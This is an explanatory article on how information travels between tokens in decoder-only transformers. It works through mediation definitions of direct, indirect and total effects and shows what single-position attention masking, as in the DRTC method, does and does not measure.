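# Direct and total causal effects in transformers: what blocking one attention path removes and what it leaves in place

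## How information from one token reaches a later one

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence by passing information between positions. Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, which work through a text from left to right and predict the next token at every position. A prediction late in a text can depend on a word near its beginning, so researchers who want to explain or audit a model often ask how much a particular piece of earlier text affects a prediction.

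The source is the earlier text, the pivot is the later position where the prediction is read out, and an intermediate token is any token between them. Information can travel from the source to the pivot directly, in one step, or indirectly, through intermediate tokens that have already absorbed it. The direct effect of the source covers only the direct route, while the total effect covers both kinds. Stopping the pivot from attending to the source closes the direct route but leaves the indirect ones open. Indirect routes exist, and are numerous, because of how the network is built.

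### The parts of a decoder-only transformer

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and from then on keeps one vector for each position, called its hidden state.

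The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Both parts add their output to the hidden state and leave the old content in place, so something that layer 3 wrote can still be available to layer 20. Elhage and colleagues introduced the picture of the running sum at each position as a "residual stream" in 2021, a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adopts this picture.

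Attention moves information between positions. From the hidden state at each position *i*, an attention head computes three shorter vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It then compares the query at *i* with the key at every position *j* that *i* may look at:

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d_k

Here d_k is the dimension of the key vectors. A softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights a(i, j) that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j a(i, j) v_j. Researchers say that position *i* "attends to" or "reads" position *j* to the extent that a(i, j) is large. A layer usually has many heads, each with its own learned matrices for making queries, keys and values.

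The causal mask prevents a decoder-only model from using later text to predict earlier text. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) describes the mask as replacing token *i*'s attention score for any later token *j* with minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. Information can therefore only move forward through the text.

The MLP, by contrast, works on each position separately. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) states that in a standard Llama-type model, if nothing can attend to a set of tokens at any layer, the MLPs cannot move their content to other positions. Every route from source to pivot therefore contains at least one attention step.

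After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the pivot by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, which gives a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The model computes this prediction from the pivot's final state alone, so the source can affect it only through information that has reached that state.

A model generates text one token at a time, and the causal mask prevents new text from changing the states of earlier positions. Software therefore stores the keys and values of all earlier positions at each layer in a key-value cache, and computes only the new position's vectors at each step. The new position receives information from the prefix, the text before it, only through this cache. The cache holds entries for the source and for each intermediate token, and the intermediate entries can already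 contain information that those tokens gathered by attending to earlier positions.

### A fact that travels in two hops

For example, a model given the text "The password is heron. Password:" predicts "heron" after the final colon. The source is the "heron" in the text, the pivot is the final colon, and the full stop is one of the intermediate tokens. The layer numbers below are illustrative.

At layer 3, the query at the full stop matches the key at "heron", so an attention head adds part of the value vector from "heron" to the residual stream at the full stop. The hidden state at the full stop now contains some information about the password, and from layer 4 onward the model computes the full stop's keys and values from that state. At layer 9, the query at the colon matches the full stop's new key, and a head adds the full stop's value, including the password information, to the colon's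 residual stream. This raises the final logit for "heron", even though the colon's attention weight on "heron" itself may have been close to zero in every layer.

Within one layer, all positions compute their attention from the states that entered the layer, so information that the full stop receives at layer 3 cannot reach the colon until layer 4. An indirect route through one intermediate token therefore needs at least two layers, and a one-layer model has no indirect routes.

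Punctuation can carry information between tokens in real models. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports that early layers of a vision-language model copy the question into the trailing punctuation and other tokens between the question and the answer, which the answer position can then read. Small models trained from scratch also learn to relay information through intermediate tokens. The model in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) first spreads its attention evenly. After 10,000 training steps, tokens in the first layer copy the token they depend on, and the last token of the sequence then follows the chain one hop per layer.

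Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced a longer relay. They split ordinary words into up to six pieces and studied how Llama 2 7B reassembles the meaning at the last piece. To test the middle pieces, they overwrote their hidden states with states from a second run in which only the first piece was different. The middle tokens were identical in both runs, so any damage at the last piece had to come from information that had reached the middle positions from the first piece. In five-piece words, each middle position mattered only within a window of two or three layers, and the window moved about one layer deeper with each position.

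In the clearest demonstration using the cache, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (*Reading Between the Dots*, 2026) placed meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and the slot for its answer. Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 gave the question up to 15.8% of its attention, at layer 40. With filler, that share fell to 3–4%, and the attention shifted to the dots, which had themselves attended to the question. Brauer and colleagues then took pairs of sums that differed only in a fact to be recalled, such as Mozart's age at death, and copied the cached keys and values at 100 dots from one problem into the other, leaving the question unchanged. The source problem's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's candidates and became the output 13% of the time. The dots therefore carried the content, though in most cases they did not determine the answer alone.

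Once a token's information has been relayed to other positions, the model may no longer need the source token. *Language-Switching Triggers* concerns a model in which certain trigger tokens make the output change language. Zeroing the trigger's cache entries in just the late layers had no effect. The signal weakened only as the experimenters extended the deletion back toward layer 17, because by that depth the information had already passed to other positions.

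### Counting the routes

How many routes are there? Suppose each of *L* layers has one attention head and the pivot stands *n* positions after the source. Follow the information upward through the layers. At layer ℓ it moves forward by some number of positions k_ℓ, which may be zero, in which case it stays where it is on the residual stream. (A position's attention to itself counts as staying too.) The information reaches the pivot if

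k_1 + k_2 + … + k_L = n

and each way of satisfying this equation is one route. To count them, write *n* stars in a row and insert L − 1 bars to divide them among the layers. That makes L + n − 1 symbols, and a route is a choice of which *n* of them are stars. The number of routes is therefore C(L+n−1, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, obtained the same count in their analysis of causal masks.

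A direct route covers the whole distance in one hop, so one k_ℓ equals *n* and the rest are zero. There are *L* direct routes, one for each layer in which the hop can happen. With two layers and a pivot two positions after the source, there are 3 routes: a hop of two positions in the first layer, a hop of two in the second, and a hop of one in each. The first two are direct. With four layers and a distance of ten, the formula gives C(13, 10) = 286 routes, of which 4 are direct. Of the other 282, 54 use two hops, 144 use three and 84 use four.

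The number of direct routes between two tokens does not depend on the distance between them, but the total number of routes grows very fast with distance. For a 28-layer model, *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) gives 28 routes from the token just before the answer position, all of them direct, and about 3 × 10^27 from a token 100 positions back. Extra heads increase the total faster than the direct count, because each hop can use any head in its layer. In the four-layer example, having two heads per layer doubles the direct routes to 8 and raises the total to 2,720. Routes share edges, so a much smaller network can contain this many of them. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) represents a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, reading 100 tokens, as a graph of 6,302 nodes and about five million edges.

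However, counting routes does not measure influence, because some routes can contribute much more than others. In the case with three routes, suppose that the attention weights are fixed and values pass along unchanged. The pivot gives the source a weight *a* in both layers, the intermediate token gives the source a weight *b* in the first layer, and the pivot gives the intermediate token a weight *c* in the second. Leaving self-attention aside, the source reaches the pivot with total strength 2a + bc. If a = 0.01, b = 0.8 and c = 0.9, the two direct routes contribute 0.02 and the indirect one 0.72. If a = 0.4 and b = c = 0.1 in the same graph, the direct routes contribute 0.8 and the indirect one 0.01.

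Jin and colleagues replaced single tokens in 576 prompts, for four models of at most 4 billion parameters, and recorded how much the answer changed. They compared these effects with several scores computed from attention weights. One score, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could pass from a token to the answer along all routes together. In 383 of 384 prompts for the Qwen3 models, it ranked the tokens from earliest to latest, although the measured effects were almost unrelated to position. A score that used only the best single route matched the measured effects far better, with a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68. For the token that held the answer, that best route was a single jump in 94–100% of prompts.

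Indirect routes may matter more than this result suggests. Most of the tasks only required the model to look up a letter or a word and copy it, which it can do in one jump, and the prompts were at most 307 tokens long. The researchers also identified the best route from the attention weights, without testing it by cutting it. The result does show that influence cannot be inferred from the number of paths alone.

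### How indirect routes accumulate with depth

Barbero and colleagues, in *Transformers need glasses!* (2024), had earlier related the sensitivity of the last token's final state to a sum of weighted paths, and noted that earlier tokens have more of these paths. Wu and colleagues developed this into a theory of the causal mask, which they treat as a directed graph with an edge from *j* to *i* whenever *i* may attend to *j*. They multiply the attention matrices of successive layers, so that each entry of the product is the sum of all paths between two positions, each weighted by the attention along it.

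In a three-token sequence where every position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions, the third token gives each token a weight of one third in every layer. After two layers, the first token accounts for 61% of the information at the third position, and after three layers for 79%. This share grows even though no attention weight on the first token increases, because the second token has already attended to the first, so attending to the second brings in more information from the first.

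Wu and colleagues proved that in their simplified network, which has attention but no MLPs or residual connections, this drift continues until nearly all the weight is on the first token. The cumulative weight on that token approaches one as layers are added, regardless of the text. As we trace backward from any position, weight keeps moving to earlier tokens, and weight that reaches the first token stays there because no token comes before it.

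Limiting how far back each token can attend slows the movement of information but does not stop it. Under a sliding-window mask, a token can attend only to itself and a fixed number of tokens immediately before it. With a window of five tokens, information moves at most four positions per layer, so information from a source twelve positions back needs three layers to reach the later token. Any influence the source has on that token is indirect, because no single attention step connects them.

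A preference for nearby tokens has a similarly limited effect. Some models subtract a penalty from the attention score in proportion to distance, which shrinks the weight of a hop of length *k* by a factor of about e^(−mk). The hops on any route from a token *n* positions back add up to *n*, so these factors multiply to e^(−mn) on every route. One hop of ten positions is reduced as much as ten hops of one. The token's total influence then depends on this shared factor and the number of routes. Up to constant factors, Wu and colleagues find a cumulative weight of C(t+n, n) e^(−mn) for a network of t + 1 layers, which peaks near n = t/(e^m − 1). With the value they used in their experiments, m = 0.8, the peak is about 7 positions back in a ten-layer network and 22 positions back in a 28-layer one. Among the attention-only networks they trained, the deeper ones also favored earlier items more,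 even when the training data favored no position.

In real models, influence does not collapse onto the first token, largely because of the residual stream. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) included the residual stream in the calculation and estimated how much each position keeps of its own state and how much it takes from others at each layer. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, this reduced the average distance between predicted and measured influence profiles from 0.62 for the attention-only theory to 0.09. In their model, whether influence collapses in the limit of infinite depth depends on the total amount of mixing across layers, so a fixed amount per layer still leads to collapse.

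Routes also get weaker as they become more numerous. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculated the influence of every position in an untrained network, where attention is close to uniform. Each hop therefore divides the signal among all the positions it could have come from. The start of the text gains influence from its many routes and the last token from its own residual stream, while positions in the middle have many routes that are each very weak. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the sensitivities measured in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights. Because training changes the weights, an experimenter cannot infer from depth or distance how much a particular source contributes by the indirect routes.

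### The runway between source and pivot

Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, use "runway" for the collection of all indirect paths between two tokens. The later token, called the pivot, has a query that helps set its attention weight on the source. That weight governs the direct path, but the pivot has no such control over the runway. When the pivot attends to an intermediate token, that token's state already mixes its own content with information from the source, and the attention weight can only scale both together.

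Their formal result bounds how sensitive a later state can be to an earlier one. For *r* layers, the sensitivity is at most a constant to the power *r* times the pivot–source entry of the product (I + A_r) … (I + A_1), where A_ℓ is the attention matrix of layer ℓ and the identity matrix *I* stands for the residual stream. For two layers and a source before the pivot, that entry is

A_1(p, s) + A_2(p, s) + Σ_w A_2(p, w) A_1(w, s)

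with *p* for the pivot, *s* for the source and *w* for every position from *s* to *p*. The first two terms are the direct routes. The sum contains the relays, along with cases in which a position attends to itself. In each relay term the pivot's own row of weights supplies only the factor A_2(p, w); the other factor, A_1(w, s), belongs to the intermediate token. The proof treats attention weights as if they did not depend on the hidden states, and it gives a ceiling on the sensitivity, which the actual value may fall far below.

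Lee and Clark add that some absorption is inevitable because a softmax never gives an allowed position a weight of exactly zero. This is true in theory, but a weight can be too small to matter. The model can also partly filter what it reads, since a head's value matrix can discard some directions of a hidden state and keep others. But the matrix applies the same filter to every position the head reads, so it cannot isolate what one intermediate token absorbed from one source.

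A second argument is that attention has the most difficulty screening out information spread widely through the prefix. If every state the pivot can read contains the same component, that component adds the same amount to every attention score, and the softmax cancels it out. The attention weights therefore do not depend on the component, but because they sum to one, it passes into the output at full strength.

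To test whether this harms models' performance, Lee and Clark trained pairs of models with 50 to 750 million parameters. One model in each pair was standard. In the other, the attention weight on an earlier token shrank if that token resembled the one just before the pivot, which served as a rough summary of the runway. The modified models were much better at finding a five-digit passkey in texts longer than the 1,024 tokens they had trained on. At 1,280 tokens, their accuracy was above 60%, compared with below 20% for the standard models. At the training length, they were only slightly better at ordinary prediction. These results fit the runway account, but the reweighting might also help for other reasons, and the experiment did not measure how much information took the indirect paths.

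## Direct, indirect and total effects defined

To measure how much a source changes the prediction at a pivot, a researcher has to change something and compare the results, and must state exactly what changes and what stays the same. The definitions in use today come largely from medical statistics. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) considered how to separate the direct effect of an exposure from effects relayed through an intermediate variable. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) renamed their measure of a direct effect and extended the approach to chosen sets of paths.

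### Four comparisons

X is the cause, equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. The mediator M is a variable that the cause affects and that in turn affects the outcome Y. M(x) is the value the mediator would take if the cause were x, and Y(x, M(x′)) is the outcome if the cause were x but the mediator had the value it would take under x′. When x and x′ are the same, this is the outcome that would normally follow from x.

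Peña (2026), in *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects*, gives the example of an employee who switches from working in the office (X = 0) to working from home (X = 1). The switch may affect productivity directly, and indirectly by changing how much time the employee spends collaborating with colleagues. To add invented numbers, suppose the employee collaborates for M hours a week, where M is 10 at the office and 6 at home, and finishes 10 + 3X + M reports a month.

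The *total effect* is the change in the outcome when the cause changes and the mediator responds as it normally would:

TE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The employee finishes 20 reports a month at the office and 19 at home, so the total effect is −1.

The *controlled direct effect* is the effect of the cause when someone sets the mediator to the same chosen value *m* in both cases:

CDE(m) = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

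If the company requires exactly 8 hours of collaboration from everyone, the employee finishes 21 reports at home and 18 at the office, a difference of 3.

The *natural direct effect* is the effect of the cause when the mediator keeps the value it would have had without the change:

NDE = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

Here the employee moves home but goes on collaborating for the usual 10 hours, and finishes 23 reports instead of 20.

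The *natural indirect effect* is the change in the outcome when the cause stays absent and the mediator takes the value it would have had if the cause were present:

NIE = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The employee stays at the office but collaborates for only 6 hours and finishes 16 reports instead of 20, so the effect is −4 reports. For a whole workforce, each effect is the average over employees.

The total effect of −1 is the sum of a gain of 3 and a loss of 4. Pearl cites a similar case from medicine. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. The pill's total effect therefore depends on how likely the women in a study are to become pregnant, while its direct effect reflects a more stable biological relationship.

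### What it means to keep the mediator unchanged

The controlled and natural direct effects are equal for the employee because the equation for reports is linear. Pearl describes a patient for whom they differ, who takes aspirin only when taking a drug that causes headaches. The drug works only in combination with aspirin. Without the drug the patient takes no aspirin, so the natural direct effect is zero. The controlled direct effect is also zero if doctors withhold aspirin, but positive if they prescribe it. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is zero too. The drug still cures the patient, so the natural direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect.

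The relevant direct effect depends on the decision. Doctors deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment need the controlled effect at different doses. A manufacturer that hopes to remove the headaches needs the natural effect, since patients without those headaches would take only the aspirin they take for other reasons.

There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables constant cannot disable a direct path. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect does not give a valid indirect effect either. Suppose a second patient takes aspirin every day regardless of treatment. The drug cures this patient, but its controlled direct effect without aspirin is zero. The subtraction would therefore count the whole cure as mediated by aspirin, even though the drug did not change the patient's aspirin use.

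The names vary between authors. Robins and Greenland called the natural direct effect "pure". They also defined a total indirect effect, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), which keeps the cause present while the mediator changes. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014) point out in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* that this quantity and the pure direct effect always add up to the total effect, because Y(1, M(0)) cancels out. Some researchers now use "natural indirect effect" for this version instead of Pearl's. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) follow that convention in their work on transformers, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, so readers need to check which formula the name refers to.

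Richardson and Rotnitzky also describe a third way to interpret "unchanged", which is to study only people whose mediator would have the same value with or without the cause. The effect is then undefined if the cause changes everyone's mediator, which can easily happen when the mediator is continuous. Hidden states are continuous, and a source that later tokens can read will usually shift them at least slightly, so this interpretation has little use in a transformer.

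### Effects along chosen paths

When there are several mediators, a researcher may want to measure the effect along only some paths. Pearl defines this *path-specific effect* by sorting the connections between variables into open and blocked ones. An open connection carries an input that responds to the change in the cause, while a blocked connection carries the value the input would have had if the cause had stayed at its reference value. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the cause in this modified system. Blocking every connection except the direct one from cause to outcome gives the natural direct effect, and blocking only that direct connection gives the natural indirect effect.

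Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, use AZT, a drug for AIDS, to illustrate effects that follow only some causal paths. In their example, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches do not. They ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took the same antibiotics they would have taken without AZT.

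Experiments on patients cannot answer this, because the definition requires pneumonia to have two values at once. Its direct effect on survival must use the value it takes with AZT, while its effect through antibiotics must use the value it takes without AZT. Avin and colleagues proved that a path-specific effect cannot be determined from experimental data if the cause reaches some variable by an open path, and that variable then reaches the outcome by both an open path and a blocked one. Experiments can answer the corresponding question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

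They also showed that every path-specific effect that experiments *can* determine is equivalent to one obtained by blocking only connections that leave the cause. In a transformer, an edge mask blocks connections of this kind by stopping chosen tokens from attending to the source.

### Why medicine needs assumptions that a network does not

Natural effects are hard to measure in people because Y(1, M(0)) combines two incompatible situations. In a trial on smoking and heart attacks, with high blood pressure as the mediator, Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome for someone who smokes but has the blood pressure they would have if they didn't smoke. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomized crossover trial, where each participant spends time with and without the exposure, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Researchers may learn a person's blood pressure in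 both conditions from such a trial, but they don't set the smoker's blood pressure to its non-smoking value.

Researchers therefore usually rely on an assumption called cross-world independence. Roughly, it states that the outcome a person would have with the cause present and the mediator set to *m* is statistically independent of the mediator value the same person would have with the cause absent. If there is also no confounding (no hidden factor that distorts the comparisons between groups), the natural direct effect follows from ordinary data:

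NDE = Σ_m [E(Y | X = 1, M = m) − E(Y | X = 0, M = m)] P(M = m | X = 0)

This is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each mediator value is when the cause is absent.

No randomized experiment could test the independence assumption, because no one can observe the same person in both conditions at once. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, constructed a case in which the formula gives the wrong natural direct effect, even though every prediction that an experiment on the three variables could test is correct.

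A researcher can run a neural network on the same input under different conditions. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which applied mediation analysis to language models. In their worked example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes these figures to 31.5% and 2.4%. They can observe both outcomes for the same sentence, whereas a doctor can never see how one patient would have responded to two treatments at the same moment.

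Computing the nested term Y(1, M(0)) takes two runs. In the first, the researcher leaves the cause absent and stores the mediator's state, M(0). In the second, the researcher makes the cause present, replaces the mediator's state with M(0), and records the output. To get Y(0, M(1)), the researcher stores the mediator's state with the cause present and patches it into a run with the cause absent. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes this procedure for the activations of one layer at a time, and uses the stored and patched runs to compute total, natural direct and natural indirect effects.

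The same method resolves the pneumonia problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that the residual stream creates this kind of fork around every component of a transformer, since information can always bypass the component and rejoin its output later. But a researcher can store both versions of a state and choose which one each connection reads.

With fixed weights and fixed text, these calculations need no statistical assumptions. The result is the effect for that text, and averaging over many texts gives the average effect for the chosen collection. However, the combination of states used to compute Y(1, M(0)) may never arise in ordinary use, and a model may respond to it in unusual ways.

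### The definitions in a transformer

For the effect of a source on a pivot, the terms translate as follows.

| Term | Meaning in a transformer |
|---|---|
| Cause, X | Whether later tokens can read the source (1) or not (0) |
| Mediators, M | The hidden states of the intermediate tokens, at every layer |
| Outcome, Y | The logits at the pivot |

M(1) is the set of intermediate states from an ordinary run, and M(0) is the corresponding set from a run with a whole-prefix mask, which stops every position after the source from attending to the source. The pivot gets information from earlier tokens only through the key-value cache, so replacing the intermediate tokens' cached keys and values is enough to switch all the mediators between M(1) and M(0).

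Vig and colleagues changed the source word instead of hiding it, which measures the difference between the effects of two particular words. *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (2026) measures the outcome by comparing the log-probabilities at each pivot with and without attention to an earlier chunk of text. An effect size has a clear meaning only if the researcher states both the intervention and the outcome measure.

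When the cause is whether the source can be read, natural effects can be measured by experiment. Robins and Richardson showed that a natural direct effect corresponds to a real experiment if the cause can be divided into two parts, one that acts on the outcome only through the mediator and one that does not affect the mediator. For smoking, with blood pressure as the mediator, this would take something like a cigarette that did not affect blood pressure but kept all its other effects. In a transformer, the division already exists, because an edge mask can control the pivot's access to the source separately from the intermediate tokens' access. The pivot's access cannot change the intermediate states, because they come earlier in the text, and the intermediate tokens' access can affect the pivot only through those states.

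### A three-token example

In this example, a two-layer network reads three tokens: A (the source), B (an intermediate token) and P (the pivot). We write *a* for the content of A. The network has no MLPs, its attention weights are fixed, and blocking one connection doesn't change the other weights. The initial contents of B and P cancel out of every comparison, so we can ignore them.

In the first layer, B gains 0.8a from A, and P gains 0.1a. In the second layer, P gains another 0.2a from A, plus 0.5 times the state of B, which now contains 0.8a. P therefore ends with

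0.1a + 0.2a + 0.5 × 0.8a = 0.7a

Of this, 0.3a came directly from A and 0.4a came through B. There are four possible outcomes, depending on which tokens can read A:

| | B can read A | B cannot read A |
|---|---|---|
| P can read A | 0.7a | 0.3a |
| P cannot read A | 0.4a | 0 |

The top left entry is the ordinary run, Y(1, M(1)), and the bottom right is Y(0, M(0)). The total effect is the difference between them, 0.7a. The natural direct effect is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), or 0.3a, and the natural indirect effect is Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), or 0.4a.

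Starting from the ordinary run, a mask that stops only P from reading A removes 0.3a from P and leaves 0.4a, or 57% of A's influence on P. A mask that stops only B from reading A removes 0.4a and leaves 0.3a. P loses the full 0.7a only when both masks are applied. A researcher who masked A only from P, and took the result for A's whole influence, would underestimate that influence by more than half.

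The pivot-only mask compares the two entries in the left column of the table, where B has already read A, while the natural direct effect defined above compares the two in the right column, where B has not. In Pearl's terms, the mask measures the natural direct effect of the opposite change, from readable to unreadable, with the sign reversed. Both comparisons give 0.3a because the network is linear. Its equations are M = γX and Y = αX + βM, with α = 0.3a, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.8a. The direct effect is α for any value of M, so the controlled and natural direct effects are equal. The indirect effect is βγ, and the total effect is α + βγ. In a real transformer, the softmax and the MLPs can make the two comparisons differ.

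### Direct relative to which mediators?

The 0.3a is a direct effect only because B was the one mediator named. Suppose we also treat the state of P after the first layer as a mediator. The 0.1a that P picked up in that layer then counts as indirect, since it passes through a named state on its way to the final one. The network has not changed, and neither has the total, but the division has:

| Named mediators | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
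|---|---|---|
| B after layer 1 | 0.3a | 0.4a |
| P after layer 1 | 0.6a | 0.1a |
| Both | 0.2a | 0.5a |

The same is true outside neural networks. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) includes an example in which an effect is direct with respect to one variable even though part of it passes through another variable that the researcher has not named as the mediator. When there are several mediators, the direct effect is the part that bypasses all of them (*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, 2026).

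This matters when comparing studies of transformers, because their mediators differ greatly in size. Vig and colleagues use single neurons and attention heads, among others. If the mediator is one head, the direct effect includes everything that travels through the other heads and the residual stream, even information relayed by intermediate tokens. The direct effect can therefore be much larger than the effect of the pivot's own attention to the source.

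Leaving an intermediate token off the list of mediators has a similar result. Suppose the example has a fourth token, C, between B and P, which relays a further 0.2a from A to P. If a researcher names only B as a mediator, the direct effect rises from 0.3a to 0.5a, but masking P from A still removes only 0.3a. The two figures match again once C is also counted as a mediator.

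## What happens when a single position is stopped from reading the source

The pivot-only mask sets the pivot's attention scores for the source to minus infinity and leaves every other position's attention unchanged. Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout, which masks chosen attention connections, in 2023 to study how language models complete factual statements. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the experiment on 672 statements such as "Beats Music is owned by". They stopped the final token from reading the subject, "Beats Music", in nine consecutive layers at a time. The probability of the right answer dropped clearly when the blocked layers were somewhat past the middle of the network, both in GPT-2 and in Mamba models, which have a different architecture.

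In February 2026, Waldemar Chang of Johns Hopkins University introduced *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, a method based on the same mask. It applies to reasoning traces, the long texts in which some models work through a problem before answering. Chang wanted to know which earlier parts of a trace steer the model at points where it could go more than one way.

Masking one position leaves the trace exactly as the model wrote it, which avoids the drawbacks of two alternatives. If an experimenter edits an early passage and keeps the later text, the model reads text that it might never have written after the edit. If the model instead writes a new continuation from the edit onward, the result may differ so much from the original that the two are hard to compare step by step.

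### How DRTC scores a piece of reasoning

The model first generates one trace, using the most probable next token at each step. Chang cuts the trace into chunks of 16 tokens, which are the sources. The prompt is not one of the sources, so DRTC never masks or scores it.

The method then looks for pivots. Each position *t* in the trace gets a score:

pivot score = H_t + (1 − margin_t) + 0.5 S_t

H_t is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. The margin is the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. S_t is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between a window of tokens just before *t* and a window just after it. DRTC selects the eight highest-scoring positions that are far enough apart and applies a softmax to their scores to give each a weight *u*. The weights are nearly equal,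 with the largest typically 0.15 to 0.17, compared with 0.125 if all eight were the same.

For each pivot and each earlier chunk, DRTC sets the pivot's attention scores for the chunk to minus infinity in every layer and head, then recomputes the prediction. Let *s* be the list of log-probabilities for all possible next tokens in the ordinary run, and *s′* the same list under the mask. The difference e = s − s′ is the chunk's effect on the prediction at that pivot.

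A large effect does not necessarily push the model toward the path it took, so Chang also defines a unit vector, *g*, that points from the log-probabilities at the first pivot to those at the last. The directional effect δ is the dot product of *e* and *g*.

Suppose the vocabulary contained only "yes" and "no". At the first pivot the model gives each a probability of 50%, and at the last it gives "yes" 90%. The direction *g* is about (0.34, −0.94). At a pivot in between, "yes" has a probability of 70%, which falls to 60% when the pivot cannot read a certain chunk. The effect *e* is (0.15, −0.29), and δ is about 0.32. A positive δ means the chunk pushed the prediction in the same direction as its overall change from the first pivot to the last, whether or not that direction was correct.

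Most of the 0.32 comes from "no", the less likely token, because a small change in a low probability causes a large change in its logarithm. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands, tokens the model would almost never write can therefore supply much of the score. The direction also depends on where the first and last pivots fall. If one comes before a verb and the other before a number, *g* partly reflects the kind of word that fits in each place.

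The final score of chunk *i* adds up its directional effects at the pivots:

DRTC(i) = Σ_k u_k w_ki δ_ki

DRTC first rescales the δ values within each pivot. The factor w_ki is a gate between 0 and 1 that is larger when masking the chunk causes a larger drop in the logit of the pivot's top token.

### What the mask changes and what it leaves alone

| Changes | Stays the same |
|---|---|
| The pivot's attention weights | The written text |
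| The pivot's hidden states, and the queries, keys and values computed from them | The hidden states, keys and values of all earlier positions |
| The prediction at the pivot | What those earlier positions read |

The mask does not make the model recompute the keys and values of the intermediate tokens, which it computed while those tokens could read the source. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) notes the same property in its own knockouts. Because of this property, the experiment only has to recompute the pivot's own states, and whatever information the intermediate tokens took from the source is still available to the pivot.

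In the password example from the first section, the masked colon could still get "heron" from the full stop. A small effect when only the pivot is masked is therefore weak evidence that the source did not matter.

The same limit applies to a score summed over eight pivots. Chang masks the chunk at one pivot at a time, so when the mask is at the fifth pivot, the first four still contain what they read from the chunk. If the chunk changed what the model computed at the first pivot, and the fifth pivot read that result from the first, the fifth pivot's score would leave that influence out.

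The mask measures the natural direct effect of making the source unreadable, with the sign reversed and the mediators at their actual values. Chang describes the result as a pivot-local counterfactual and does not present it as an estimate of mediation through the entire prefix. Measuring the natural indirect effect, which this mask leaves out, requires another run with a whole-prefix mask.

The source can have a direct effect on a prediction even when the content of that prediction came from elsewhere in the text. Suppose a text asks which of several cities is furthest north and then lists the cities with their latitudes. The pivot may read the question in an early layer and, in a later layer, use it to form the query that picks out a city from the list. Masking the question at the pivot can then change the answer, although the name of the city came from the list. The whole change counts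 as a direct effect of the question because it began with the pivot's own reading of it.

The effect of a mask also depends on which layers it covers. Endy and colleagues blocked nine layers at a time, so the final token could pick up information about the subject before the blocked layers and carry it through them in its residual stream. DRTC's mask covers all layers, which prevents this. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), which blocks the final position from reading parts of a prompt in windows of five layers, warns that the effect depends on both the window and the prompt.

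### Earlier text is lost along with the source

By the middle layers, the hidden state at a source position contains information gathered from earlier text, so the mask blocks the pivot's access to that information as well.

In the three-token network from the previous section, the pivot P gets 0.3a from the source A directly and 0.4a through B. Suppose a token Z with content *z* comes before A, and A takes 0.6z from it in the first layer. When P reads A in the second layer with strength 0.2, it receives 0.2a, which is part of that 0.3a, and also 0.12z. Masking A from P therefore removes 0.3a + 0.12z. The measured effect leaves out the 0.4a that A sent through B and includes 0.12z that came from Z.

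If A is a meaningless filler token, *a* is zero and the entire measured effect comes from Z. The rows of dots in the experiment by Brauer and colleagues come close to this case, because hiding them from the answer position would also hide part of the model's information about the question. Masking measures how much reading certain positions matters, which can differ greatly from how much the words there matter.

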